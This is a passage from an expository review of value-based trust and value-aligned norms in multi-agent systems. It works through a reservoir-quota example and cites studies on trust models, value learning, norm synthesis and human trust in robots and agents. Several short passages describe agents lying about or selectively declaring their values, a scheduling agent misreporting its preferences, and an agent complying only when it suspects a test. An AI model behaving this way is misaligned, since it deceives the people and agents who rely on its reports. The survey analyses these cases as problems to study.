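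For longer chains, Chhogyal and colleagues add up the scores along the chain, but they acknowledge that the total doesn't show whether the last person shares the farmer's values. Suppose the farmer values only fairness, the contractor values fairness and speed, and the technician values only speed. The farmer's score for the contractor is 1, and the contractor's bold score for the technician is also 1. The total of 2 looks good, but the technician, who opens the pump, doesn't hold the one value the farmer cares about.

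### Problems with the count

The model gives every value equal weight. If fairness and income were the only relevant values, the two farmers who rank them in opposite orders would get the highest possible score with each other, though only one of them would stop at the quota. Chhogyal and colleagues recognise that the model ignores priorities and suggest adding a measure such as Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance between these farmers would be one, the maximum for two values.

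The count also depends on how finely someone divides up the values. If the farmer and contractor replaced "fairness" with "fair shares" and "fair procedures", their score would rise from 1 to 2 even though neither of them had changed.

Chhogyal and colleagues say that if trust is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, but their value-based score is a whole number that can be negative, and they never rescale it. They also set β aside as unimportant, so the weighted sum can't yet combine a record with a set of values.

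A simple fix, which isn't in the paper, is to rescale the score to between 0 and 1. The farmer has four values, so her score for anyone lies between −4 and 4. Adding 4 and dividing by 8 turns the contractor's score of 1 into 0.625. If she gives this score and his reliability equal weight, a record worth 0.75 would make her trust in him about 0.69. If he had no record, her trust would be 0.31 with reliability set to 0, or 0.56 with reliability starting at 0.5, as in the beta estimate. Nobody has shown that these numbers are probabilities, for example that contractors with a score of 0.625 do what is wanted five times in eight.

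The bigger problem for norm trust is that the model predicts whether an agent will help with a task rather than whether it will keep a norm. If the farmer and contractor both valued speed, daring and a large harvest, he would score 3 with her, but he might also be willing to overdraw on her behalf. In the inequality g ≤ p·s + v, only the values that the quota serves contribute to v, the weight that restrains an agent when it could profit from a violation. A shared love of big harvests is more likely to increase g, the gain from a violation.

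To use the model for norm trust, neighbours could compare the contractor's values with those the quota serves instead of with their own. If the quota serves fairness and caution, he scores 0 because he holds one and conflicts with the other. This score at least counts the relevant values, provided the neighbours can solve the separate problem of agreeing on which values the quota serves.

Even an agent with the right values may have to choose between them. Chhogyal and colleagues give the example of a driver who respects traffic rules but runs a red light to get someone to hospital, putting being helpful ahead of being law-abiding. Their basic model rules out such cases by assuming that every action advances all the values the agent attaches to it. They call this a strong assumption and sketch a version that subtracts points for shared values that the action would set back. That version would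 require information about how each action affects each value, which the neighbours would need most during a drought.

### False and selective declarations

The model also assumes that A can see B's values and that programmers have put them into the agents explicitly. If A has to ask B about them, B can lie. A contractor who knows what the farmer wants can score a perfect 4 by claiming to value fairness, thrift, caution and tradition. A farmer who hires whoever scores highest will then choose the liar over the honest contractor, who scores 1.

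The contractor could also mislead her without saying anything false. If he lists only fairness, thrift and privacy, leaving out speed and daring, his score rises from 1 to 2. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar trick in scheduling. A calendar agent that reports only its favourite time, instead of all the times it could manage, can force the others to accept that time if it suits enough of them.

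Other agents sometimes guess what an agent has left out. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents communicated over Slack on behalf of employees who secretly wanted to avoid a colleague called Bob. In 62 runs, an agent acting for one data scientist considered whether the other data scientist was also avoiding Bob, usually by reasoning from its own employee's secret. Some agents decided not to ask, and one worried about raising a personal matter in a channel that Bob could read. Agents can therefore suspect hidden preferences, but they may do so by assuming that others are like themselves. An agent that reasoned this way at the reservoir would suspect everybody if it was cheating and too few others if it was honest.

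Chhogyal and colleagues suggest replacing B's actual values with the values that A believes B has. This makes the model more realistic, but A still needs some evidence for those beliefs. Choices are better evidence than declarations, because acting against one's own values usually means giving up something one wants. For example, a contractor who doesn't value caution would have to give up water to act as if he did, but he could claim to value it without giving up anything.

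### Inferring values from choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring it the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's observed actions and looks for rewards that would explain them. Preference learning instead uses a person's judgments about which of two courses of action is better.

In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's value system as a set of weights. Each possible course of action gets a score for each value, and the agent chooses the course with the highest weighted total.

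In their example, a driver can take a short route through the city or a longer one by highway. The city route is quick but burns a lot of fuel in traffic, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city's total is −5.6 and the highway's is −5.4, so she takes the highway even though she cares more about efficiency.

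Someone who watched her might easily conclude that she cares more about sustainability. All that her choice shows is a range of possible weights. If w is efficiency's share of the total weight, she prefers the highway whenever

−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) > −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w),

which means that w is less than about 0.73. Drivers with a w of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 would all take the highway. An observer needs choices between other routes, with different costs in time and fuel, to tell these drivers apart.

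The method has two steps:

1. It learns what each value means in the setting, from comparisons of how well different courses of action serve that value. These comparisons also give the size of the difference.
2. It looks for the weights under which an artificial agent would behave like the observed agent. It adjusts them until the two take the same actions in the same situations about equally often.

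Comparisons are useful in the first step because an observer can learn little from an agent's good conduct about how it views the options it rejects. If an agent always picks option a over b and c, an observer can't tell from its choices which of b and c it thinks is worse. A neighbour deciding how far to trust the agent may want to know what it would do if a were unavailable.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, six simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise gave different weights to professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving people at all costs). The method recovered every weight to within about 0.002 and correctly predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

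In the other simulation, ten agents chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method matched their choice of routes and predicted at least 95% of their preferences, but some of the weights it estimated were wrong. One agent's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method estimated about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that saved time tended to save fuel too, so different weights could explain the same trips.

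This error hardly matters for predicting trips on the same roads, but it could matter a great deal for trust, because the method credited an agent with a value it didn't have. A farmer may stay within her water quota only because pumping less lowers her electricity bill. As long as saving water also saves money, she looks the same as a neighbour who cares about the reservoir. If electricity became free, only the neighbour would still have a reason to stay within the quota.

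The results are also close to a best case, because the method had two advantages it would not have with real neighbours. The observed agents were simulations that acted on their values and considered other things only to break ties. The second step used their actual decision rules instead of estimating them from a limited number of observed trips.

Changing the incentives can separate motives that usually go together. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes AI models that cooperate because it benefits them from models that value the other party's welfare for its own sake. It proposes experiments that vary the rewards for cooperating or add incentives to cooperate, such as reputation systems and repeated dealings.

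The same idea works with the quota. If the neighbours cut back their inspections and an agent knows this but still complies, the neighbours can raise their lowest estimate of its v. They take a risk each time they cut back, though, and an agent that suspects a test may comply just to pass it.

Estimating values for one agent at a time would be slow in a large district. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group agents with similar values and learn one set of weights for each group. They measure how often a group's weights rank two courses of action the same way as an individual agent in the group. For 15 simulated firefighters, the rankings matched 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best alternative they tested. For 28 simulated drivers balancing achievement, safety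 and comfort, they matched 90.8% of the time, compared with 89.0%.

This method learns by asking agents which options they prefer, so an agent that wants to look trustworthy can answer falsely. Newcomers also remain a problem, because the method needs a fair amount of data from each one before it can assign it to a group, although a few dozen answers may be easier to get than ten seasons of conduct. The method sometimes found two groups with different values but the same best course of action, so nobody could have told them apart even by observing their behaviour perfectly.

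Both methods assume that agents mean roughly the same thing by each value, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that they may not. Fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. If one farmer thinks fairness means equal shares of water and another thinks it means shares in proportion to land, Chhogyal's model counts fairness as a value they share, even though they would disagree about which of them had betrayed the other's trust.

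Knowing another agent's values doesn't determine how an agent will respond to them, either. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), simulated agents could learn how much a partner cared about others. When the partner was fairly caring, this learning most helped agents with moderate concern for others, and even for them it raised mutual cooperation only from 46.9% to 52.8%. Agents with little concern for others mostly refused to cooperate even after learning that their partner was cooperative. Similarly, a farmer who correctly judges from her neighbour's values that he is safe to trust may respond by taking advantage of him.

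### Comparing trust scores

An agent that can't observe another agent may ask others for their opinion of it. Koster argues in *Why does trust need aligning?* that agents can't simply exchange trust scores, because different agents may calculate the scores differently. In *Talking about Trust in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer call such scores "meaningless" without some form of alignment, which is a way to translate one agent's scores into another's.

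The farm kept the quota in eight wet seasons and broke it in two droughts. A strict neighbour counts all ten seasons and gets 0.75. A lenient neighbour thinks anyone may overdraw in a drought to save their cattle, so he leaves those two seasons out and gets 0.9. Neither is lying or has missed anything. But if the lenient neighbour passes on his 0.9 without explanation, the strict one will trust the farm more than she would if she had seen its record.

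Some earlier systems discarded unusual scores as unreliable. Koster objects that this treats an honest agent with different standards like a liar. It throws away useful information and may damage the honest agent's reputation. Another system learned how far each agent's scores usually differed from its own and adjusted for the average difference. That doesn't work well when the difference depends on circumstances. Our two neighbours agree completely about a farm that has only been through wet seasons, so an average correction would make their scores less accurate there and correct too little for droughts.

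Agents could avoid the problem by sending each other everything they know about past dealings and letting each recipient calculate its own score. But they may not all have the same information, and some of it may be private.

Koster's solution starts with dealings that both agents have observed. One agent sends a trust score and describes the dealings behind it in factual terms that both understand. The other calculates its own score from the same dealings and compares the two. At the reservoir, the strict neighbour would learn that for a record with two drought overdraws in ten seasons, the lenient one's 0.9 corresponds to her 0.75. After enough such comparisons, she could interpret his score for a farm she had never watched, if he told her enough about the circumstances for her to find a similar case.

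The factual terms are essential. If a buyer says she doesn't trust Alice because Alice sold her a "lemon", the listener needs to know what the buyer counts as a lemon. For the same reason, "he took 12% more than his share in August" would be a much better basis for comparison at the reservoir than "he overdrew unfairly".

This method can cope with some dishonesty. If an agent always exaggerates by the same amount, the listener can learn to correct for it, as it would for an agent that scores more generously. But an agent could still deceive the listener by being honest about the farms they have both watched and lying only about the others.

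## How can a norm be checked against the values of those it binds?

The neighbours would have to look at the quota itself to tell who would keep it, even if they knew one another's values perfectly. Farmers may all object to the quota despite having the same values, or all have reasons to keep it despite having different ones.

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) point out that a norm applies to the whole group, while values belong to individuals. A norm can therefore suit the group's values overall and still conflict with those of some members. Measuring how well a norm fits the group's values requires comparing it with each agent's values, which in turn requires some idea of its likely effects.

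### Scoring a norm by its consequences

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, judge a norm by where it leads. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Each such move is a transition.
2. Apply the norm, which changes the transitions. Without taxes, for example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has the whole salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state in which she has 80% of it. A quota removes the transitions in which a farm takes more than its share.
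3. Describe each value as a preference between states. For a given agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that gives how much the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s.
4. Follow the paths, or sequences of transitions, that are possible under the norm, and average the preference over every step:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps).

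A positive score means the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers. Subtracting one norm's score from another's gives their relative alignment. Most systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling some at random.

The score is specific to a particular agent, because two agents may mean different things by the same value. Sierra and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. They compare no tax, a flat tax of one-third, and a progressive tax that cuts a gain of 6 to 3 and a gain of 9 to 4. One player always makes the same move and the other chooses at random.

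The progressive tax always scores best for an agent who wants the smallest gap between the players, relative to the richer player's total. The flat tax does no better than no tax for this agent, since taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Agents who care about both equality and their own gain could also truthfully say that they value equality, but they mostly have no favourite unless the other player always defects.

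### Two quotas for the reservoir

Suppose the reservoir holds 60 units of water. A wet season brings in 60 more over several months, and a dry one brings in 10. Two farms share the water, and last season the large farm took 30 units and the small one took 10. The farmers are considering two rules:

- The fixed rule gives each farm 20 units every season.
- The land rule gives the large farm 30 units and the small one 10 in a wet season, and halves both amounts in a dry one.

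For simplicity, both farms in this example take exactly what the rule allows. The amount of water left in the reservoir can then follow four paths over two seasons.

| Weather | Water under the fixed rule | Water under the land rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | 60 → 80 → 100 | 60 → 80 → 100 |
| Wet, dry | 60 → 80 → 50 | 60 → 80 → 70 |
| Dry, wet | 60 → 30 → 50 | 60 → 50 → 70 |
| Dry, dry | 60 → 30 → 0 | 60 → 50 → 40 |

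One value is security against drought. Its preference at each step is the change in stored water divided by 100. Under the fixed rule, the changes over the eight steps add up to −40 units, an average of −5 per step, so the score is −0.05. Under the land rule, they add up to +40 units, so the score is 0.05.

The other value is equal shares. The preference is the fall in the gap between the farms, where the gap is the difference between their draws divided by their total draw. Last season's gap was 20/40, or 0.5. The fixed rule cuts it to 0 in the first season and keeps it there. Dividing that fall of 0.5 by the two steps gives a score of 0.25. The land rule leaves the gap at 0.5 and scores 0.

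If both values count equally, the fixed rule scores higher, with 0.10 against 0.025 for the land rule. But its security score is only slightly negative, at −0.05, even though one of its four paths ends with an empty reservoir. The scores also depend on weighting every path equally, which Sierra and colleagues do for simplicity and acknowledge is unrealistic. If four seasons in five were dry, the security scores would be −0.20 for the fixed rule and −0.04 for the land rule.

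A score of 0 can also mislead, because the method measures gains. If the farms had taken equal shares last season, the fixed rule would preserve them but score 0 on equal shares, and the land rule would score −0.25. The rules would still differ by 0.25, so relative alignment is the safer figure to use.

In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) score two norms for a self-driving car on safety. "Always drive slow" scores 0 because the car stays safe throughout, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. Their formula is close to that of Sierra and colleagues, but it averages the steps within each path before averaging across paths. Suppose one path loses 0.9 in a single step and another gains 0.1 in each of three steps. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives −0.15, and Barez and Torr's gives −0.4, because the short path counts as much as the long one. The two formulas agree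 when all paths have the same length. Barez and Torr say nobody has yet validated their formalism empirically.

Both formulas apply only to rules that someone has proposed. At the reservoir, for example, a combined rule could give each farm 20 units in a wet season and 10 in a dry one. It would score 0.25 on equal shares and 0.05 on security, matching the better of the other two rules on each value.

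### Searching for better norms

*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses a computer search to find norms. In its simulation, 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100 and pay taxes into a common fund. Ten always try to evade tax. The fund earns 5% and then goes back to the agents. Twelve numbers define the norms: a tax rate for each of five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one-half) and the size of the fine.

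Each set of norms was scored on the simulation's state after ten rounds, averaged over 500 runs. When a preference is just the change in a quantity, such as the water in the reservoir, this method ranks norms in the same order as the earlier one, because the changes along a path add up to the difference between its end and its beginning.

Equality was 1 minus twice the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness, which was high when the evaders ended up poor, was twice the proportion of evaders who were in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, then looked for the best norms for each value separately.

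The best norms for equality scored 0.95, with tax rates between 20% and 35% for every group. The best norms for fairness scored 0.93. They taxed the poorest group at 1% and the two richest at 72% and 66%, and gave 42% of the fund to the middle group. Undetected evaders tended to rise into the upper groups, so the norms took wealth from those groups and gave it to the middle group, where most agents paid their taxes. Many honest agents became poorer as a result, but this didn't lower the fairness score because Montes and Sierra had defined fairness only by what happened to evaders.

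To measure how much each norm contributed, they used the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average rise in the score when that norm is added, over every order in which the norms could be introduced. Until a norm is introduced, it has a setting that changes nothing, such as a tax rate of zero.

| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
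| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The contributions to equality add up to 0.62, which is the whole improvement over the starting score of about 0.33 for wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100. Taxes produced nearly all of this improvement. Fairness depended on the other three norms much more than equality did, because a fine is useless if nobody catches the evaders.

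Montes and Sierra also checked how well the norms for one value served the other. They call values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms score at least d on every value. The norms for fairness scored 0.60 on equality, but the norms for equality scored −0.28 on fairness, meaning only 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) also defines a combined score that multiplies the two, with an exception so that two negative scores don't make a positive one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give 0.09, whereas their average is 0.5.

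### When groups want different things

Those scores all reflected the point of view of a single evaluator, such as a tax authority. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022) adapted the simulation so that different groups held different values. The government wanted equality and the middle group wanted fairness. The richest group wanted the largest possible share of total wealth, the second richest wanted to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the poorest wanted a low tax rate. The remaining group was given no value.

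The search used by Riad and colleagues keeps a set of norms if no other set does better on one value without doing worse on another. The remaining sets make different trade-offs between the values, and someone still has to choose among them. For each value, they also report the norms that served it best.

| Norms that do best on | Equality score | Richest group's share of wealth | Tax rate for the poorest group |
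|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 20% | 1% |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 32% | 0% |
| The richest group's wealth | −0.60 | nearly 100% | 98% |
| The second richest group's gain | −0.49 | 86% | 0% |
| A low tax rate for the poorest | −0.23 | 65% | 0% |

The poorest group could get exactly what it had asked for and still live in a society where the richest fifth owned 65% of the wealth. Other norms in the table also tax it at almost nothing and leave the others far more equal, so its stated value is a poor guide to which norms it should accept. (The fairness scores are hard to interpret, as they go up to 7, although the formula that Riad and colleagues give can't exceed 1.)

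Equality conflicts with the richest group's wealth, since no norms can maximise both, but it may be compatible with fairness. When Riad and colleagues searched for norms that served only equality and fairness, they found some that scored above 0.999 on equality and also reached the highest fairness score. Because there are so few evaders, pushing all of them into the poorest group hardly affects overall equality. The clash that Montes and Sierra found between the two values therefore probably came from optimising for equality alone rather than for both values together.

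The search method also matters. Riad and colleagues ran four algorithms 30 times each. The algorithm that did best on average with two values was among the weaker ones with five. The one that did very badly with two values was, on one measure, among the best with five. A district that relied on a single algorithm could easily miss a better quota.

### Selecting norms from a list

Some groups already have a list of possible norms and only need to choose among them. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramià, 2021) describes the aim as finding the set of norms that best fits the society's preferences among values. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), a program looks for the set with the highest total score and rules out norms that conflict. According to Riad and colleagues, Serramia's team applied this method to proposals that French citizens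 had submitted to the National Assembly.

Adding up points can let several norms that support a lesser value outweigh one that supports a greater value. Suppose the district ranks security above fairness, and a norm earns 3 points for supporting security or 2 for supporting fairness. If one security norm conflicts with two fairness norms, the fairness norms win by 4 to 3. Serramia and colleagues later developed qualitative methods that avoid this problem by ranking sets of norms by the order of the values they support.

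Montes and Sierra object that this line of work assumes which values each norm supports. Someone listing these values for the reservoir might say that the fixed rule supports security, since any quota limits pumping. They would have to follow the rule's paths to find that two dry seasons leave the reservoir empty. But a simulation needs a model of the weather and of everyone's behaviour, and a group may trust its own judgment about a norm more than the model.

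### Combining different priorities

A society's preferences among values have to come from its members, who may disagree. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri and colleagues combine value systems using a technique called lp-regression, which finds the compromise closest to everyone's position. The number p determines how much large disagreements count.

Suppose three farmers divide a total weight of 1 between security and equal shares. Two of them give security 0.8, and the third gives it 0.2. The compromise is the weight w that minimises

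|0.8 − w|^p + |0.8 − w|^p + |0.2 − w|^p.

When p is 1, only the total distance counts. Moving w from 0.8 towards the third farmer takes it the same distance away from each of the other two, so the compromise stays at 0.8, the majority's value. When p is 2, large distances count for more and the compromise is the average. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, so the compromise is the value that makes this distance as small as possible.

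The choice of p can determine which quota the farmers get. With weight w on security, the fixed rule scores 0.25(1 − w) − 0.05w and the land rule scores 0.05w. The fixed rule scores higher when w is below about 0.71.

| p | Weight on security | Distance from each of the two | Distance from the third | Winning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Land rule |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Fixed rule |
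| Without limit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Fixed rule |

The winner changes when p is about 1.4 because the method of combining the farmers' values changes, while the water and the values themselves stay the same. Barez and Torr likewise warn that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian methods can greatly affect the outcome.

Protecting the furthest member also rewards exaggeration. If the third farmer claims to give security no weight at all, the compromise stays at 0.8 when p is 1, but falls to about 0.53 when p is 2 and to 0.4 as p grows without limit. If nobody could check what agents declared, they would have an incentive to declare extreme positions.

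The farmers could avoid the argument over p by adopting the combined rule, which beats the other two at any weight between 0 and 1. They would then agree on a norm without agreeing on how to rank their values, and some theorists think this is all a group needs. When no such rule exists, someone has to choose p, and the farmers may disagree about that choice because it is a judgment about fairness.

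### Members hidden by the average

Suppose ten farmers score a quota, and nine give it 0.3 while the tenth gives it −0.6. The average is positive, at 0.21, but the tenth farmer has no value-based reason to comply, so her v in the inequality g ≤ p·s + v is at most zero. If the gain from overdrawing is 10 and the expected sanction is 4, she will overdraw. Some of the others may stop complying if they see her do it, as people did at the red light after watching one person jump it.

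For norm trust, the lowest score may therefore matter more than the average. Montes and Sierra's measure of compatibility uses the lowest score across values, and a group could likewise take the lowest across agents. But then one farmer who values only a large harvest would give almost any quota a low score for the whole group. It would make more sense to rely on sanctions for her than to redesign the quota around her. A low score from a farmer whose cattle die under the quota is a better reason to change it.

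None of these methods shows how to convert a score into v, or whether better-fitting norms increase compliance. In the tax simulations, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, so no agent decides whether to keep a norm. The designers also choose and define the values. Montes and Sierra treat this as an advantage because it keeps the meaning of the values under human control, but the people bound by a norm may not accept the designers' definition of fairness.

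Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, come closer to addressing compliance by letting agents with different values choose strategies. Two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma that Sierra and colleagues used, but without the taxes. Each looks for the strategy that scores highest on its own value, and they are in equilibrium when neither could score higher by changing only its own strategy.

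In one version, each agent could choose only how often to cooperate. When one valued personal gain and the other valued equality, both ended up defecting every time. Defecting was always more profitable for the first agent, and the second achieved perfect equality by copying it. Similarly, a farmer who cares only about equal shares might not object to emptying the reservoir, provided her neighbour takes as much as she does.

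In another version, the agent that valued equality could respond to the other's last move. It copied that move, which made cooperation profitable for an agent interested only in gain, and both ended up cooperating. The agents' values were the same in both versions, so whether they cooperated depended on whether one could respond to what the other did.

How well a norm fits the values of a group's members can also change after the group adopts it. Ajmeri and colleagues say a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, but they expect any such equilibrium to be temporary, because members come and go and their values change. At the reservoir, a quota that suited every farm when the farmers signed it could stop suiting them all as soon as one farm changes owners.

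## Do people trust others more when values are shared?

In Chhogyal and colleagues' model, an agent trusts another more when they share values. Psychologists and engineers have studied whether people do the same with institutions, robots and chatbots, but mostly by asking people how much trust they feel. Few studies test whether people would act on that trust, for example by leaving their share of the water unguarded.

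### Trust in institutions

Most people can't judge whether a pesticide or a nuclear power station is safe, so they have to rely on whoever manages it. Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist proposed that people trust managers who seem to share their values. They call this salient value similarity, because only the values that seem to matter in the situation count. A farmer will care whether a reservoir's manager puts drought security ahead of cheap water, but she may not care whether he shares her love of tradition.

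This theory separates trust based on shared values from confidence based on past performance. A farmer might be confident in the manager because the reservoir hasn't run dry in 20 years, yet not trust him because she thinks he would favour the town in a drought. Either attitude can lead people to cooperate. Confidence resembles the record-based estimates of Jøsang and Ismail and, like them, is little help when circumstances are new.

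Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values increase trust in the people and institutions behind a technology, and this trust makes the technology seem more beneficial and less risky. The model explained the students' answers very well. The link between perceived risks and benefits weakened once the analysis controlled for trust, which suggests trust influenced both.

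They used "social trust" to mean a willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment or public health, according to the definition quoted by InterPARES Trust. This is closer to norm trust than Lee and See's definition, because people expect a regulator to do its duty rather than advance their personal goals.

It is hard to tell whether shared values cause trust. Someone who dislikes genetically modified food might conclude from this alone that its regulators don't share her values and can't be trusted. Her answers would then show a link between values and trust even though neither belief caused the other. *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2006) compares value similarity with two rival approaches to trust, one of which explains trust by such prior attitudes. It tests a model that combines the approaches,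 using three British datasets on genetically modified food.

Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the field and concluded that most of its studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. He also found that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people surveyed, so a result about nuclear power may not apply to a reservoir.

The measure also mixes shared values with shared goals. Siegrist and colleagues wrote that people judge whether an agency shares their "goals, thoughts, values, and opinions", so someone could score an agency as similar because it wants the same outcome, even if it doesn't hold the same values. The example of the two farmers who both want the biggest harvest showed that a shared goal is a poor guide to who will keep a quota.

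### Five advisers and a hostage

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tried to vary value similarity directly, using artificial agents. Their 89 participants filled in a questionnaire used to rank Schwartz's ten values for each person, then imagined entering a building to rescue a hostage, with advice from five agents.

Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. Each then gave advice that expressed two of the participant's values. Agent A expressed the two the participant ranked highest, B the next two, and so on down to E. An agent that stood for security, for example, told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police. Since all the agents had the same information, differences in competence shouldn't have affected trust much.

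After meeting each agent, participants rated how similar it was to them and how much they trusted it. The Kendall correlation between similarity and trust was 0.46, which means that in a random pair of ratings, ignoring ties, the one with higher similarity also had higher trust about 73% of the time. Similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. Predictions of trust based on similarity were still off by about one point on a five-point scale.

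However, participants did not perceive the differences in similarity that the experiment was designed to create. On average, they felt more similar to agent B than to agent A. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored the intended order and used only the participants' own similarity ratings, so the result is a correlation. A participant who liked an agent's advice for some other reason may have rated it highly on both similarity and trust.

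Another problem is that the correlations for benevolence and willingness, two components of trust, pool 436 ratings from the same 89 people. Someone who scores every agent generously would strengthen these correlations even if she saw no difference between the agents.

Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the expected order did not hold partly because the questionnaire measured values in general. Where participants felt closer to B than to A, A's advice often expressed self-direction or universalism, while B's often expressed security or stimulation, which matter more in a rescue. This supports the focus of salient value similarity on the values that matter in the situation at hand. It also gives neighbours a reason to compare an agent's values with those the quota serves.

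When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72% of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust, though nobody's safety depended on the choice. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

### A robot that weighs health against time

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust changes with experience. In their task, a person searches a series of sites that may contain threats. At each site, a robot recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle first, which is slow but safe, or going in without it. The person then decides which to do.

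The person and the robot share two goals, protecting health and saving time, but they may weigh them differently. If w is the weight on health, the weight on time is 1 − w. In the simulation, meeting a threat without protection carries a penalty of 10w, and using the vehicle carries a penalty of 10(1 − w) whether or not there is a threat.

Trust follows a beta distribution, as in Jøsang and Ismail's reputation formula, and its average is

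trust = a / (a + b).

After each site, the person checks whether the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative, by her own weights. If it did, a rises, and if it didn't, b rises. The size of each increase differs between people. Suppose a and b both start at 4, and one person adds 1 to a after good advice and 2 to b after bad. Her trust starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.56 after good advice or falls to 0.4 after bad.

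Bhat and colleagues simulated missions in which the chance of a threat at each site was either 0.3 or 0.7. Differences in weights reduced trust in the robot much more in the dangerous missions, especially when the robot was bold and the person was cautious. The costs above suggest why. A robot with a w of 0.4 has no reason to recommend the vehicle, because using it costs 6 and meeting a threat costs only 4. For a person with a w of 0.8, meeting a threat costs 8 and using the vehicle costs 2, so she will judge the robot's advice bad wherever there is a threat, which is at 30% of sites in the safer missions and 70% in the dangerous ones.

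Sharing values didn't always protect trust, either. When the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low, particularly if threats were rare. Suppose both have a w of 0.95 and the chance of a threat at a site is 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.95 for going in unprotected and 0.5 for using the vehicle, so the robot rightly recommends the vehicle. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the person concludes that the robot wasted her time, because she judges its advice by the outcome rather than the odds.

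A cautious reservoir agent could lose trust for the same reason. If it always holds back water in case of drought, but droughts are rare, even a farmer who shares its caution may come to see it as a poor adviser.

The human study involved 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each completed three missions of 40 sites, with threats at 23 of them, and worked with a different version of the robot each time:

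- The non-learner assumed that the participant shared its own fixed weights.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated her weights and adopted them as its own.

| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
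| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The adaptive learner earned much more trust than either of the others. Knowing a person's values made almost no difference to trust unless the robot also acted on them. Participants also found the work easier with the adaptive learner and thought they performed better, but the differences in actual performance weren't statistically significant.

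People's choices may have matched the adaptive learner's advice more often because it recommended what they were already going to do. Bhat and colleagues point out that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same decisions with all three robots. The extra matches therefore don't prove that people relied more on the adaptive learner.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to a person's values helps when a robot starts without a good estimate of them. In their simulation, it helped only if the person also cared about something to which the robot initially gave too little weight. When the simulated person gave health less than half of the total weight, a robot with fixed, equal weights did just as well as one that adapted. The human study included only dangerous missions, so it didn't test whether differences in values matter less to real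 people when the danger is low.

### Language-model assistants

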